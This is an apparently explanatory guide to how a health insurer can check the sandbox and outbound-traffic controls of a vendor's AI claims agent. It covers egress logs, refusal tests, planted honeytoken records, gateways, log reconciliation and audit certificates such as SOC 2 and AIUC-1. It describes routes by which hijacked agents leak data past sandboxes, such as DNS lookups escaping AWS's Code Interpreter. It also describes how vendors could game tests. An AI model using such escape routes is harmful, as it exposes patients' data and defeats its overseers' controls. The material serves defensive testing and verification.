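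Most of the ledger's cost came from making connections wait for their records, which added an average of 259 milliseconds to each new one. If the insurer's agent opens four connections per claim (one to read it, one to the model provider, one for code lookups and one to submit the finding), the extra time is

4 × 0.259 seconds × 40,000 claims ≈ 41,400 seconds, or 11.5 hours.

The vendor can divide those hours among many machines, and each claim would take only about a second longer. That short delay is worth accepting to have a record before any data leaves. Reusing connections between requests would save time, but an entry for each connection would then give less detail about individual requests. The insurer should ask for an entry per request wherever the supervisor can read the traffic.

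Each Omega policy check takes 39.8 milliseconds, so the checks would add about a third of a second per claim if the insurer's agent made all eight database and lookup requests its egress policy allows. Omega was 7% slower per step than ordinary VMs and 36% slower than containers, partly because protecting the graphics processor slows the model. It was 5 to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential VM. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the missing isolation would add at most 0.03%, based on the measured overhead of switching between privilege levels.

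Li and colleagues measured a processor overhead of about 0.04% for the supercomputing system's verifier at the one-second setting. Monitoring the system calls adds more overhead. In tests that only repeated one operation, it slowed file reads by 28.3%, file opening by 24.0% and network connections by 4.0%. An agent that mostly waits for a model would slow down far less. In controlled studies of larger workloads, overhead stayed below 5% in 14 of 16 configurations.

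### What a perfect record leaves open

Even with a complete and genuine record in which every connection went to an approved destination, the insurer doesn't know what the agent sent. In the sample entries, the agent sent the model provider 52,400 bytes, which could be one claim with instructions or something else of the same size. And if an approved service relays data to another site, the log won't show that transfer.

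The record may also contain little about what happened inside the sandbox. Tracekit Box records a script that runs a hundred commands as one command, plus anything those commands did at the exits. Airlock records file accesses but combines the reads and writes for each open file into one entry. It doesn't record incoming traffic, so an investigator might see that an agent tried to contact a strange address without finding the text that made it do so. Otsuka and colleagues note that an accurate audit trail can't show whether the intention behind an action was legitimate.

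A clean record also doesn't show that the policy was sensible. If version 3 of the insurer's policy had allowed a whole cloud storage service, an upload to an attacker's folder there would appear as "Allowed". Li and colleagues make the same point about their own system, which doesn't count an action as a violation if the limits fail to cover it. The insurer should therefore read the policy itself, as well as check that its hash matches the one in the record.

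If the supervisor stored the full text of each request, the insurer could check exactly what the model provider received, but the vendor would then hold a second copy of nearly every claim.

### When the log itself holds sensitive data

Even a log that omits full requests can reveal medical information. An entry showing that the agent looked up the code for an HIV test while working on claim 18,344 is a health record for anyone who can link the claim number to a patient. Command lines and file names can also contain patients' names. Tracekit Box, for example, sends its signer the full text of each command started from the host and up to 4 kilobytes of text supplied with it.

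Attacks can also put sensitive data in the log. If a hijacked agent tries to send out a diagnosis in a name lookup, a log that stores the requested name will also store the diagnosis. Even if the supervisor refuses the lookup, the diagnosis may still end up in a file that more people can read than the original claim.

The insurer can avoid much of this by deciding which fields the log needs. A random job reference can replace the claim number, and the insurer can keep the list that links the two. The time, program, destination, size, decision and policy version are enough to answer most questions about connections. For code lookups, the log can record that the request had the approved form without including the code.

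If a vendor has to prove the exact value of a sensitive field, the log can store a hash of that field combined with a secret random value. Without the random value, someone could hash all 65,000 medical codes and see which one matches. *Tracekit Box* uses such a method for some of the records it exports, so a reader can confirm that an entry exists and hasn't changed without seeing what it contains.

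Deletion is harder, because a tamper-evident log is designed to make removal obvious. The vendor in the earlier example promised to delete its supervisor's log after 90 days, but it couldn't remove any records it had copied into a ledger like Airlock's. It would do better to anchor only hashes in the ledger and keep the readable records elsewhere. After 90 days, it can delete those records and any secret values used in hashing them. The hashes remain, but they no longer help anyone recover the data.

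The vendor also needs a separate chain for each purchaser, or the insurer may have to read other customers' entries to check its own. Airlock keeps a separate collection in the ledger for each sandbox, and Tracekit Box exports a separate file for each job.

A log can be sensitive even after names and contents are removed. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the pattern of events across an organisation shows in detail what its agents do. For the insurer, that pattern could show when it processes claims, which services it depends on and which jobs triggered refusals. Investigators need to link events across agents and time, but protecting privacy means breaking those links. Otsuka and colleagues find no current framework that resolves this conflict. The insurer can still limit the exposure by restricting who may read the full log and by sending only hashes to the outside anchor.

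## What can a purchaser check for itself?

The insurer now has an egress policy, a description of the sandbox, and perhaps an attestation report and a signed egress record. The vendor either wrote these or runs the machines that produced them. The insurer can rely less on the vendor's word by comparing some of this evidence with its own observations.

The table lists seven checks, starting with the one that relies most on the vendor. The costs are rough estimates for a service of this size.

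| Check | What a pass shows | Rough cost | How a vendor could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the vendor's documents | The vendor makes specific claims | One or two days | The documents are out of date or describe a plan |
| Inspect exported settings | The written policy matches the agreed one | A day, then minutes per change if a program does it | The vendor exports one file and runs another, or the sandbox never starts |
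| Watch a live refusal test | One sandbox blocked certain attempts on one occasion | A few days to prepare, an hour to repeat | The vendor prepares a special sandbox for the test |
| Test in a trial account | The product can enforce the policy in tests that the insurer chose | About a week, plus fees | Real claims run under looser settings |
| Plant marked fake records | Nobody has yet used the marked details where the insurer can see it | A few days, then a year or more of monitoring | Whoever copies the data never uses those details |
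| Route traffic through the insurer's own gateway | What crossed the gateway | Several weeks, then permanent upkeep | Data leaves the vendor's machines by another route |
| Run the agent in the insurer's own cloud account | The insurer's own firewall limits where the agent's tools can send data | Months, then permanent upkeep | Someone misuses the text that the model receives |

### Documents and exported settings

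The definitions of terms are the most useful thing to look for in a vendor's documents. AWS's Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents, had a network setting called "Sandbox". Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes how researchers used name lookups to take files out of it while the service still reported that network access was disabled. AWS considered this intended behaviour and changed its documentation to mention the lookups. According to BeyondTrust (2026), whose researchers found the problem, AWS closed the route in April 2026, a month after the public disclosure.

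Exported settings are more specific than documents, and a program can compare them with the agreed policy after every change. AWS offers an automatic rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that fails any customer-created Code Interpreter whose network setting is "Public" or "Sandbox". Such checks cover only the configured settings. LatticeFlow's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)*, a similar check for agents hosted by Anthropic, carries a notice that it doesn't verify enforcement while the agent runs.

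Correct settings don't help if the sandbox never starts. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents a case in which the software lacks the privileges to create a sandbox, prints a warning and runs the command without one. A careless vendor could run commands this way for months and still pass a settings review.

A reviewer can also check the wrong list. METR, which evaluates AI models, advises users of its agent platform to check the final list of permitted destinations before a sensitive run. But METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* adds that this list is empty when the platform's proxy is in use, because the real list is in a separate network policy. A reviewer who read only the empty list would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't reach anything.

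Running the policy through a simulator doesn't prove what the live proxy will allow either. In an example from AI Agent Assembly, a project with its own egress proxy, the simulator refuses a site that the live proxy would allow, because the two match site names differently.

### A refusal test for the insurer's agent

In a refusal test, someone attempts connections that the policy forbids and confirms that they fail. The test also needs permitted connections that succeed, because a failed request on its own may only mean that the network was down (Aident AI, *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*).

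The attempts should come from a small test program inside the sandbox. If the insurer instead asks the agent to open a forbidden site and the agent declines, the request may never reach the supervisor. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* notes that the agent enforces behavioural rules itself, so a refusal test has to check the limits outside the agent rather than those rules.

The insurer should own the server that the agent is forbidden to reach in the test. A vendor's screen can display "refused" even if data got through, but the insurer can check its own server to see whether anything arrived. If it also runs the name server for its test domain, it can see whether a DNS lookup got out.

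Here is a test based on the insurer's egress policy. It uses invented claims in a disposable sandbox with no real credentials.

| Attempt | Expected result | Where the insurer looks, besides the supervisor's log |
|---|---|---|
| Read the assigned claim | Works | Its database log |
| Submit a finding in the fixed form | Works | Its database log |
| Send one request to the model provider | Works | The reply |
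| Look up one medical code | Works | The reply |
| Read a different claim | Refused | Its database log |
| Send free text to the code-lookup service | Refused | The error message |
| Contact the lookup service from a program other than the lookup tool | Refused | The error message |
| Contact the insurer's test server by name | Refused | The test server's log |
| Contact the same server by numeric address | Refused | The test server's log |
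| Look up a new random name in the test domain | Refused | The test name server's log |
| Contact a private test address on the vendor's network | Refused | The log of the machine at that address |
| Contact the cloud's metadata service, which can hand out credentials | Refused | The error message |
| Read the assigned claim while the supervisor is switched off | Fails | Its database log |

The internet has two numeric address systems, IPv4 and IPv6, and a rule may cover only one. *Egress Validation (NET-EGRESS)*, a test plan for a commercial sandbox, requires the same limits on both. It also requires traffic to stop when the proxy fails, which the last row tests.

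The row for the private test address relies on the vendor more than the others do, because the vendor has to set up that address. The insurer shouldn't scan the vendor's network for other addresses. For the metadata service, Aident AI recommends requesting only the base address and never a page that returns credentials.

Each of the first 12 attempts should appear in the supervisor's log with the right time, program, destination, decision and policy version. If any entry is missing, the test has failed, even if the sandbox blocked everything it should have, because the same gap could hide a connection that succeeded. This problem is realistic. METR describes its own proxy's log as "best effort" and warns that it can lose records, although the proxy still enforces the rules.

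A dishonest vendor could tighten the settings on one sandbox just for the test. The insurer can make this harder by choosing when to test and giving little notice. It can also check that the test sandbox has the same attested software and policy hash as the machines that process real claims.

### Testing in a trial account

In a trial account, the insurer can run the same test without the vendor's staff choosing the sandbox or watching the results. According to a post on haitmg.pl, one AWS customer did this in each of Code Interpreter's three network modes, using one script that tried name lookups, outbound connections, calls to AWS's own services and the metadata address. Scripts that audit a customer's settings miss any Code Interpreter that uses AWS's defaults, according to the post, so the live test covered something a settings review could overlook.

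An insurer without staff to write such a script could start with ControlPlane's Sandbox Probe, which runs inside a sandbox and reports what it can reach.

The main weakness of a trial account is that the vendor may treat it differently from a paying customer's account. The difference may be innocent, for example if trials run on older machines, or it may be deliberate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest model provider could recognise well-known test questions, answer those with the advertised model, and use a cheaper one for everything else. A vendor could similarly apply its advertised egress restrictions only to test traffic, if that traffic is easy to recognise. The insurer should therefore repeat the tests in its production account, with realistic invented claims and at times the vendor can't predict.

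### Planting marked records

The insurer can also use marked records to detect what happens to data after it leaves the insurer's view. It invents a patient, gives the patient an email address and phone number that appear nowhere else, and includes the patient's claim in the job. If anyone writes to that address, the data has gone somewhere it shouldn't have. Security specialists call such a record a honeytoken. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to Lance Spitzner, whose original categories included dummy database records.

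The best evidence that this works is *CanaryTrap* (Farooqi, Musa and colleagues, 2020), which gave marked email addresses to 1,024 Facebook apps and monitored the inboxes for more than a year. It caught 16 apps whose addresses received email from senders with no recognisable connection to the app. *CanaryTrap* also tried to use fewer addresses by identifying each app by a combination of two shared ones, but this caught only 9 of the 16. The insurer should therefore give each vendor its own marked patients.

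Even so, a purchaser can't always tell from a marked record who leaked it, because the vendor, the model provider and their subcontractors may all have received the same record.

Marked records are much better at detecting bulk theft than the theft of a single file. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the probability that a thief who picks one record at random picks a marked one:

k / (m + k),

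where k is the number of marked records and m is the number of real ones. If the insurer plants 40 marked claims among its 40,000, the probability is 0.1%. A thief who takes 1,000 claims at random has about a 64% chance of taking at least one marked claim, and for 3,000 claims the chance is about 96%.

These figures are upper limits on detection, because the thief also has to use the marked details in a way that the insurer notices. An email address works well as bait because spammers and advertisers want to use it, but someone who steals diagnoses may never write to a patient. The formula also assumes that the thief can't tell invented records from real ones, so an invented patient needs a plausible history. The insurer must keep its own list of invented patients, or it may pay their claims.

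A variation can detect some uses of data for training AI models. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) proposes inserting pairs of invisible character sequences into documents. If a model is later trained on the documents, it may produce the second sequence of a pair when given the first.

To guard against coincidence, the auditor creates K pairs, publishes one, and keeps the rest as controls. The auditor raises an alarm only if the published pair ranks in the top k by how often the model completes it. The probability of a false alarm is then at most k/K, or 5% for a top-five ranking among 100 pairs. The insurer has to be able to query the trained model, and a company that strips invisible characters before training would defeat the method.

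### A gateway that the insurer owns

A gateway passes on, limits and records traffic, like the proxy that the insurer could run for selected requests. InfoQ's *AWS Ships Claude Apps Gateway as Self-Hosted Control Plane for Claude Code* (2026) describes a gateway that customers host themselves to control model requests from Anthropic's coding and desktop apps in one place. Cloudflare lets customers configure proxies for agents that run on its service, and these proxies can restrict destinations and add credentials.

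The insurer can give the vendor reason to use the gateway by setting its claims database to accept connections only from the gateway, and by storing the only key to its account with the model provider there. The vendor then can't fetch a claim or use that account without leaving a record in the insurer's own log.

A gateway outside the vendor's network reliably records what went in and what traffic came back through it. But once a claim has reached the vendor's machine, the gateway can't stop that machine from sending a copy somewhere else by another route, or prove that no such route exists.

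Maintaining the gateway also takes work. METR's documentation describes some programs that ignore proxy settings, and so can't reach any permitted site, and others that reject the proxy's certificate. If the gateway decrypts traffic, the insurer has to protect the gateway as carefully as the claims database.

### Running the agent in the insurer's own cloud account

If the agent's tools run in the insurer's account, the insurer sets the firewall and can see all the traffic the tools send. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup where the tools run on the customer's machines while the model and the program that directs it stay with Anthropic. To confirm where the tools run, the customer asks the agent to write the machine's system details to a file, then looks for that file on its own machine.

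Tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, and transcripts remain there until the customer deletes them. The service also isn't eligible for data covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, so a US health insurer couldn't use it for real claims. The *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists another option that moves the whole agent service to the customer's infrastructure.

The insurer should check what moves into its account, because buying a service through a cloud account doesn't mean the data stays there. InfoQ (2026) describes two ways to use Anthropic's models through AWS. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS processes the data. With Claude Platform on AWS, the customer signs in and pays through AWS, but Anthropic processes the data outside AWS's boundary.

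An insurer that runs the agent itself can also make the careless mistakes a vendor could make. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for securing the sandbox, restricting egress, protecting keys and deleting logs, all of which are easy to get wrong. After the disclosure about Code Interpreter, one expert advised customers to move critical work from "Sandbox" mode to a private network in their own account. Gębala tested that option on 26 April 2026 and reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that name lookups still got out unless the customer added a separate firewall for them.

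For the insurer, refusal tests in the production service and a gateway in front of the claims database are probably the best value. Running the agent in-house makes sense only if the insurer's cloud team is at least as capable as the vendor's.

### Reconciling the logs

Reconciliation means matching entries in the vendor's signed egress record with those in the insurer's own logs. The insurer needs a separate credential for this vendor, a job reference that appears in every log, and clocks that agree to within a second or so. A program can then match entries by reference, destination, time and approximate size, so a person has to examine only the unmatched ones.

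| What the insurer finds | Possible innocent cause | More worrying cause |
|---|---|---|
| Its database log has a read that the vendor's record lacks | An automatic retry that the vendor logged only once | Someone used the vendor's credential outside the sandbox |
| The vendor's record has a database read that the database log lacks | The request failed on the way | The vendor's record contains a false entry |
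| The gateway has a model request that the vendor's record lacks | The logs cover slightly different periods | The vendor's recorder misses some traffic |
| The vendor's record has a model request that the gateway lacks | A test that used another account | The agent has a second route to the model provider |
| Both logs have the request, but the sizes differ greatly | One log counts compressed data | Something added or removed data on the way |

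Suppose the insurer's database log shows 40,012 reads with the vendor's credential, but the vendor's record shows only 40,000. Nine of the extra reads are for a claim that the agent had requested a second earlier, and look like an automatic retry. The other three came from an address outside the sandbox at two in the morning. They may mean that an employee of the vendor opened three patients' files, even though 99.97% of the reads match. The insurer should investigate every unmatched line instead of accepting a small error rate.

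Some logs have to be turned on before the run. TechInformed reports that, for Claude Platform on AWS, AWS's activity log includes administrative operations by default, and that logging model requests is optional. If the insurer discovers this after an incident, it can't recover the missing entries.

Reconciliation can find missing entries only for traffic that touches one of the insurer's systems, so it can't replace an attested sandbox with no other exit.

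### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the insurer makes 300 attempts to get data out of the sandbox, and all of them fail. If each attempt independently had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts would be

(1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean result would therefore happen less than 5% of the time, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3/n. Drug researchers use the same approximation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

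| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | The same rate applied to 40,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 400 claims |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 40 claims |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 4 claims |

Even a limit of 1% would allow 400 leaks if every claim contained an attack of the kind tested. Most claims won't contain one, but the insurer can't know in advance how many will.

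The limit applies only to the kinds of attempt the insurer sampled. Three hundred attempts to reach unlisted websites do not test name lookups. Real attackers will also keep looking for a method that works, rather than choosing methods at random.

Repeating a test is most useful where results vary. A firewall rule either covers an address or doesn't, so trying the same address 300 times on one machine reveals little more than trying it once. The insurer should spread its attempts over different machines and times. A model's response to a hostile sentence varies much more, so the insurer can learn more from 300 invented claims with different harmless instructions, such as "contact this test address".

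In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harmful events. The insurer should likewise confirm that its test server would have recorded a successful attempt, for instance by first contacting it from outside the sandbox. If any attempt gets through, the vendor should fix the cause and the insurer should restart the count.

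### When a result expires

A test result describes the service as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a new environment. Which tests the insurer needs to run depends on what changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Tests with hostile instructions in invented claims, and the count of clean attempts |
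| New tool or connector | The whole refusal test, with new rows for the tool |
| Changed egress policy or supervisor | The settings review and the whole refusal test |
| New subcontractor | The document review, with a new set of marked records |
| No known change | A short refusal test every day and the full one every three months |

The last row is necessary because a vendor may not know that something has changed. BeyondTrust's timeline shows that AWS rolled back its first fix for the lookup problem. A customer who tested while that fix was in place could have passed, then become exposed again without changing anything. Default settings change too. An earlier version of Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks everything except web traffic to approved sites. In a later version, Docker lets users add rules for other kinds of traffic.

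The insurer also can't count on detecting a model change itself. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from compressed, cheaper versions of the same models using only their replies. Their classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although earlier research had reached about 98% accuracy in telling entirely different models apart. These were 2025 tests on older models, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes output-only methods as being of limited use against realistic substitutions. The vendor therefore has to tell the insurer about model changes, unless the model provider offers attestation.

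### What no outside test can establish

The insurer can't test what the vendor does with data it received legitimately. One of the vendor's employees could read old claims, or the vendor could keep a backup past the deletion date or use the findings to improve a product for other customers. None of this requires a connection the insurer can see.

A written confirmation doesn't prove that a vendor deleted the data. When Farooqi and colleagues asked Facebook apps to delete their data, 48% didn't respond, and a few continued to use the data after confirming that they had deleted it. The researchers caught those few only because the apps used the marked addresses. They couldn't have distinguished an app that kept the data without using the addresses from one that deleted it.

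To answer such questions, the insurer needs someone with access to the vendor's systems and staff, and a contract that grants that access. Replacing names and policy numbers with random references also helps, since the vendor can't misuse details it never received.

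## What do audits, certificates and regulations already cover?

An auditor can inspect the vendor's settings, staff records and deletion logs, which the insurer can't. Most established vendors already pay for at least one audit or certificate, and will offer it when the insurer asks about the sandbox. Few of the common audits and certificates require anyone to examine an agent's outbound traffic, so the insurer has to find out what the auditor checked.

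### How a SOC 2 report comes about

For a SOC 2 report, the vendor first describes its system: the service, the software, the people who run it, and the boundary of what the report will cover. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the vendor chooses whether to include the others. The AICPA publishes criteria for each category, but the vendor chooses the controls to meet them. An independent accounting firm, which the vendor selects and pays, tests those controls and gives an opinion.

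A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The Type 2 report is much more useful, but the auditor normally checks only a sample. For example, if the egress policy was inactive in 5% of the thousands of sandboxes a vendor started during the year, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have a 28% chance of finding it active in all of them (0.95^25).

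Two of the current criteria come close to addressing the insurer's concern. CC6.6 covers protection against threats from outside the system's boundary, and CC6.7 covers restricting the transmission and removal of information to authorised users and processes. A vendor might try to meet CC6.7 with encrypted connections and a ban on USB drives, without limiting which addresses its agent can contact. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, SOC 2 deals with the separation of customers' data in the infrastructure but not in the agent's reasoning. Details from one patient's claim could stay in the agent's working memory during the next claim without breaking any control that the auditor tested.

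The AICPA has proposed new criteria, and according to Umesh the draft includes points on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and training data management, among other AI risks. These "points of focus" help an auditor apply a criterion but aren't separate tests that every vendor has to pass. Sandboxes and outbound limits aren't among the topics Umesh lists. The insurer shouldn't wait for the new criteria, which would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier. Comments on the draft close on 15 January 2027.

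### Looking for the sandbox in a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 reports often run to a hundred pages or more, but the insurer can find most of what it needs in eight places.

| Part of the report | What the insurer hopes to find | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | An unqualified opinion on the service it is buying | "Except for" wording, or a different product |
| System description | The agent, its sandbox and the supervisor, by name | Only the vendor's older web application |
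| Categories | Confidentiality as well as security | Security alone |
| Subcontractors | The model provider and the cloud company, with an account of how the vendor checks them | No mention of the model provider |
| Customer's duties | Duties that the insurer can carry out | The customer has to restrict the agent's access itself |
| Tests | The auditor inspected live egress rules and a sample of changes | The auditor only interviewed staff or read a policy |
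| Exceptions | None that concern the sandbox, or a clear account of the repair | Unapproved firewall changes, with a vague reply from management |
| Dates | A recent period in which the agent was already running | The period ended before the agent launched |

Subcontractors are the biggest problem, because under the usual "carve-out" method the auditor doesn't test their controls. The vendor only has to show that it monitors them. The report therefore often excludes the model provider, which receives the text of every claim. The insurer then needs the model provider's own report and must check that it covers the service the vendor uses.

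An auditor can find failures and still give an unqualified opinion, so exceptions are easy to miss. For example, if 2 of 25 sampled firewall changes had no approval, the auditor may decide that other controls made up for the missing approvals. The failure matters more to this insurer than to the auditor, because one bad firewall change can open a fourth destination for outbound data.

A genuine audit report can be irrelevant because of the dates it covers. If a vendor's report covers 2025 and its agent launched in March 2026, the report contains no evidence about the agent, even if the auditor's opinion is favorable. Vendors often fill such gaps with a "bridge letter", a self-attestation that nothing important has changed since the audit period ended. In this case the letter would be false, because launching the agent was an important change.

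A vendor can choose whether its SOC 2 report covers the sandbox. If it lists its default-deny egress policy as a control, the auditor will have to test it. A vendor that already pays for a yearly SOC 2 report has little reason to refuse to add this control, even if it refuses an outside attestation check.

### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies and routines companies use to find and handle security risks. Its annex lists 93 controls, such as separating networks, filtering web access and preventing data leakage. A company can omit a control if it explains why in a document called the Statement of Applicability.

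The certificate on a vendor's website shows none of this. The insurer should ask for the Statement of Applicability and check the scope line on the certificate, because the certification may cover only one office or product. Even when the network controls are in scope, the standard lets the vendor decide how strict they should be. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. The vendor usually does not share the auditor's findings.

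ISO 42001 applies the same approach to the management of AI. It covers areas such as impact assessments, event logs and responsibilities towards suppliers, but doesn't require a sandbox or an egress policy. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes it as a standard for how a whole organisation governs AI, not for whether one agent is under control. The standard's main strength is that outside bodies supervise the certifiers. Sensiba, an accounting firm that issues these certificates, reports that the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, so auditors have had only about two years of accredited practice.

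### HITRUST and the AI Controls Matrix

US healthcare companies often ask their vendors for certification from HITRUST, which publishes a detailed security framework. An outside assessor scores how well the vendor meets each requirement, and then HITRUST reviews the scores and issues the certificate. HITRUST's AI security certification adds as many as 44 requirements to one of its ordinary assessments.

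This certification is more prescriptive than ISO 27001 because the vendor has less freedom to write its own controls. But the vendor can still limit the scope to the platform that stores claims and leave out the machines that run the agent. The insurer should ask for the full assessment report and check the scores for network boundaries, access by AI systems, and logging. A certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the type of assessment.

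The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a list of 243 control objectives, not a certificate. It builds on the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, whose network control comes close to an egress policy. That control requires restricting connections between environments to authorised ones, documenting a justification for every permitted service, and reviewing the settings at least once a year. A vendor that claims to follow the matrix should be able to provide those justifications. If the vendor answered the Alliance's questionnaire itself, its answers are a self-attestation unless an outside assessor has checked them.

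### What AIUC-1 requires of an agent

AIUC-1 is aimed at agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. In July 2026 AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* and the full list of requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The requirements list expected controls as "shoulds", and many also list additional controls as "mays". Five requirements in the release of 15 July 2026 relate to isolation and outbound access.

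| Requirement | Under "should" | Under "may" |
|---|---|---|
| B006: stop agents acting "beyond intended scope and authorized privileges" | Technical restrictions, for example approved services only, network segmentation or gateway rules, plus alerts when an agent exceeds its limits | "Sandboxed execution environments with configurable filesystem, network, and credential restrictions" |
| D003: restrict unsafe tool calls | Approved functions, checks on the values in a call, rate limits and logs | Human approval for sensitive operations |
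| A005: prevent exposure of data between customers | Separation of customers' data | Additional privacy technology |
| B008: protect the deployment environment | Authentication and encrypted connections | Isolation such as containers, separate VMs or dedicated graphics processors |
| A008: prevent leaks of credentials | Secure storage, for example by fetching a key only when a tool needs it | Removing keys from logs and saved conversations |

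The right-hand column lists the sandbox. The middle column lists network segmentation, but only as one example of how to limit an agent, alongside authorisation rules at each service. Under this wording, a vendor could hold an AIUC-1 certificate while its agent runs outside any sandbox on a machine with open internet access, as long as other restrictions satisfied the auditor. The certificate is still relevant because the insurer's fixed-form lookup tool needs approved functions and checked values, but the insurer has to ask what evidence the auditor accepted for B006.

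The July release also has requirements for agents that write code. B010 covers secure patterns in generated code, such as keeping database commands separate from data and confirming that a suggested software package exists. It is fairly new, since Resilient Cyber's earlier account of the standard lists only nine security requirements. A008 adds safeguards against writing keys into generated files. Both requirements address the quality of code that someone will use later. The insurer's agent writes short scripts that run once and are then discarded, so where they run matters most, but the standard makes sandboxing them optional.

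AIUC-1 does better on frequency. It calls for adversarial testing, and for outside experts to test for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, invented facts and unsafe tool calls, both at least every three months. The tool-call tests (D004) come closest to a refusal test, because the testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. The standard doesn't specify tests with name lookups, numeric addresses or a stopped supervisor. However, requirement C012 provides for tests of customer-defined risks, so the insurer could ask the vendor to add "claim text sent to an unlisted destination" to its list of risks. That would give the quarterly testers a reason to try it.

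In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The insurer should also ask which release of the standard the vendor met, because AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser considers these incentives the most important question about the certificate, and cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

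According to Sigman, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's controls, help the vendor close them, and then test the result. This may well improve the agent, but it creates another overlap, since AIUC tests repairs it helped to design. Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor, presents the arrangement as efficient and says it takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes a claim. That incentive is real, and the rating agencies had nothing like it. It is weaker for harms that produce small insurance claims or none. If an agent leaks three patients' diagnoses and nobody sues, AIUC loses nothing. HITRUST also combines roles by writing its framework and issuing certificates, but it leaves the testing to outside assessors.

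Separate auditors are only a partial safeguard, because AIUC accredits them and the vendor chooses among them. Zeltser warns that firms competing for repeat business may not examine vendors very closely. Vendors have a growing choice of auditors, and Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become fully accredited. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC have created a joint certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. With a joint report, the insurer wouldn't have to match the scopes of two separate ones. The AICPA's involvement doesn't by itself separate AIUC's roles as author, tester and issuer.

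AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". It also wrote that certificates held by a provider don't show that a particular use of AI has the right configuration and controls. This warning is somewhat credible because AIUC itself sells certificates, but it also favours AIUC's agent-specific product over broader certificates such as ISO 42001.

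The vendor largely determines how specific an AIUC-1 certificate is. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. The definition of an agentic system in AIUC's submission is a better checklist than the certificate. It includes the models, prompts, memory, tools, permissions, other agents and the deployment environment. The insurer should treat any of these parts outside the certificate's scope as unaudited.

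AIUC also suggests how to present evidence for a single risk, using an unauthorised refund as its example. The same chain works for the insurer:

1. **Risk.** The agent sends claim text to an unlisted destination.
2. **Control objective.** The agent can reach only the destinations in version 3 of the egress policy.
3. **Implementation evidence.** The supervisor's exported settings and its log.
4. **Independent test evidence.** The results of someone else's attempts to get past it.
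5. **Decision evidence.** The findings, repairs, retests and remaining risk, with the name of the person who accepted that risk.

A vendor that has passed a serious audit should be able to fill in all five items in an afternoon. A vendor that can produce only the second has a policy but no evidence of following it.

### When certificates mislead

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against false assurance of this kind. TRUSTe certified companies' privacy practices and promised to recheck them every year. According to the FTC's 2014 complaint, it skipped that check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted an order barring it from misrepresenting its certification process.

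SkyMed, which sold emergency travel memberships, displayed a "HIPAA Compliance" seal on its website. The FTC alleged in 2020 that no government agency or other outside party had reviewed SkyMed's practices, and that a database with about 130,000 membership records had been open to the internet. The settlement required SkyMed to set up a proper security programme and have it assessed by an outside party every two years. The US health department doesn't endorse any private HIPAA certification, so the insurer should give a seal like SkyMed's no weight.

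Neither case involved a SOC 2 report, but Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of those reports too. The accounting profession's remedy is peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work. The guidance may improve future reports, but it doesn't help customers who have already relied on a bad one.

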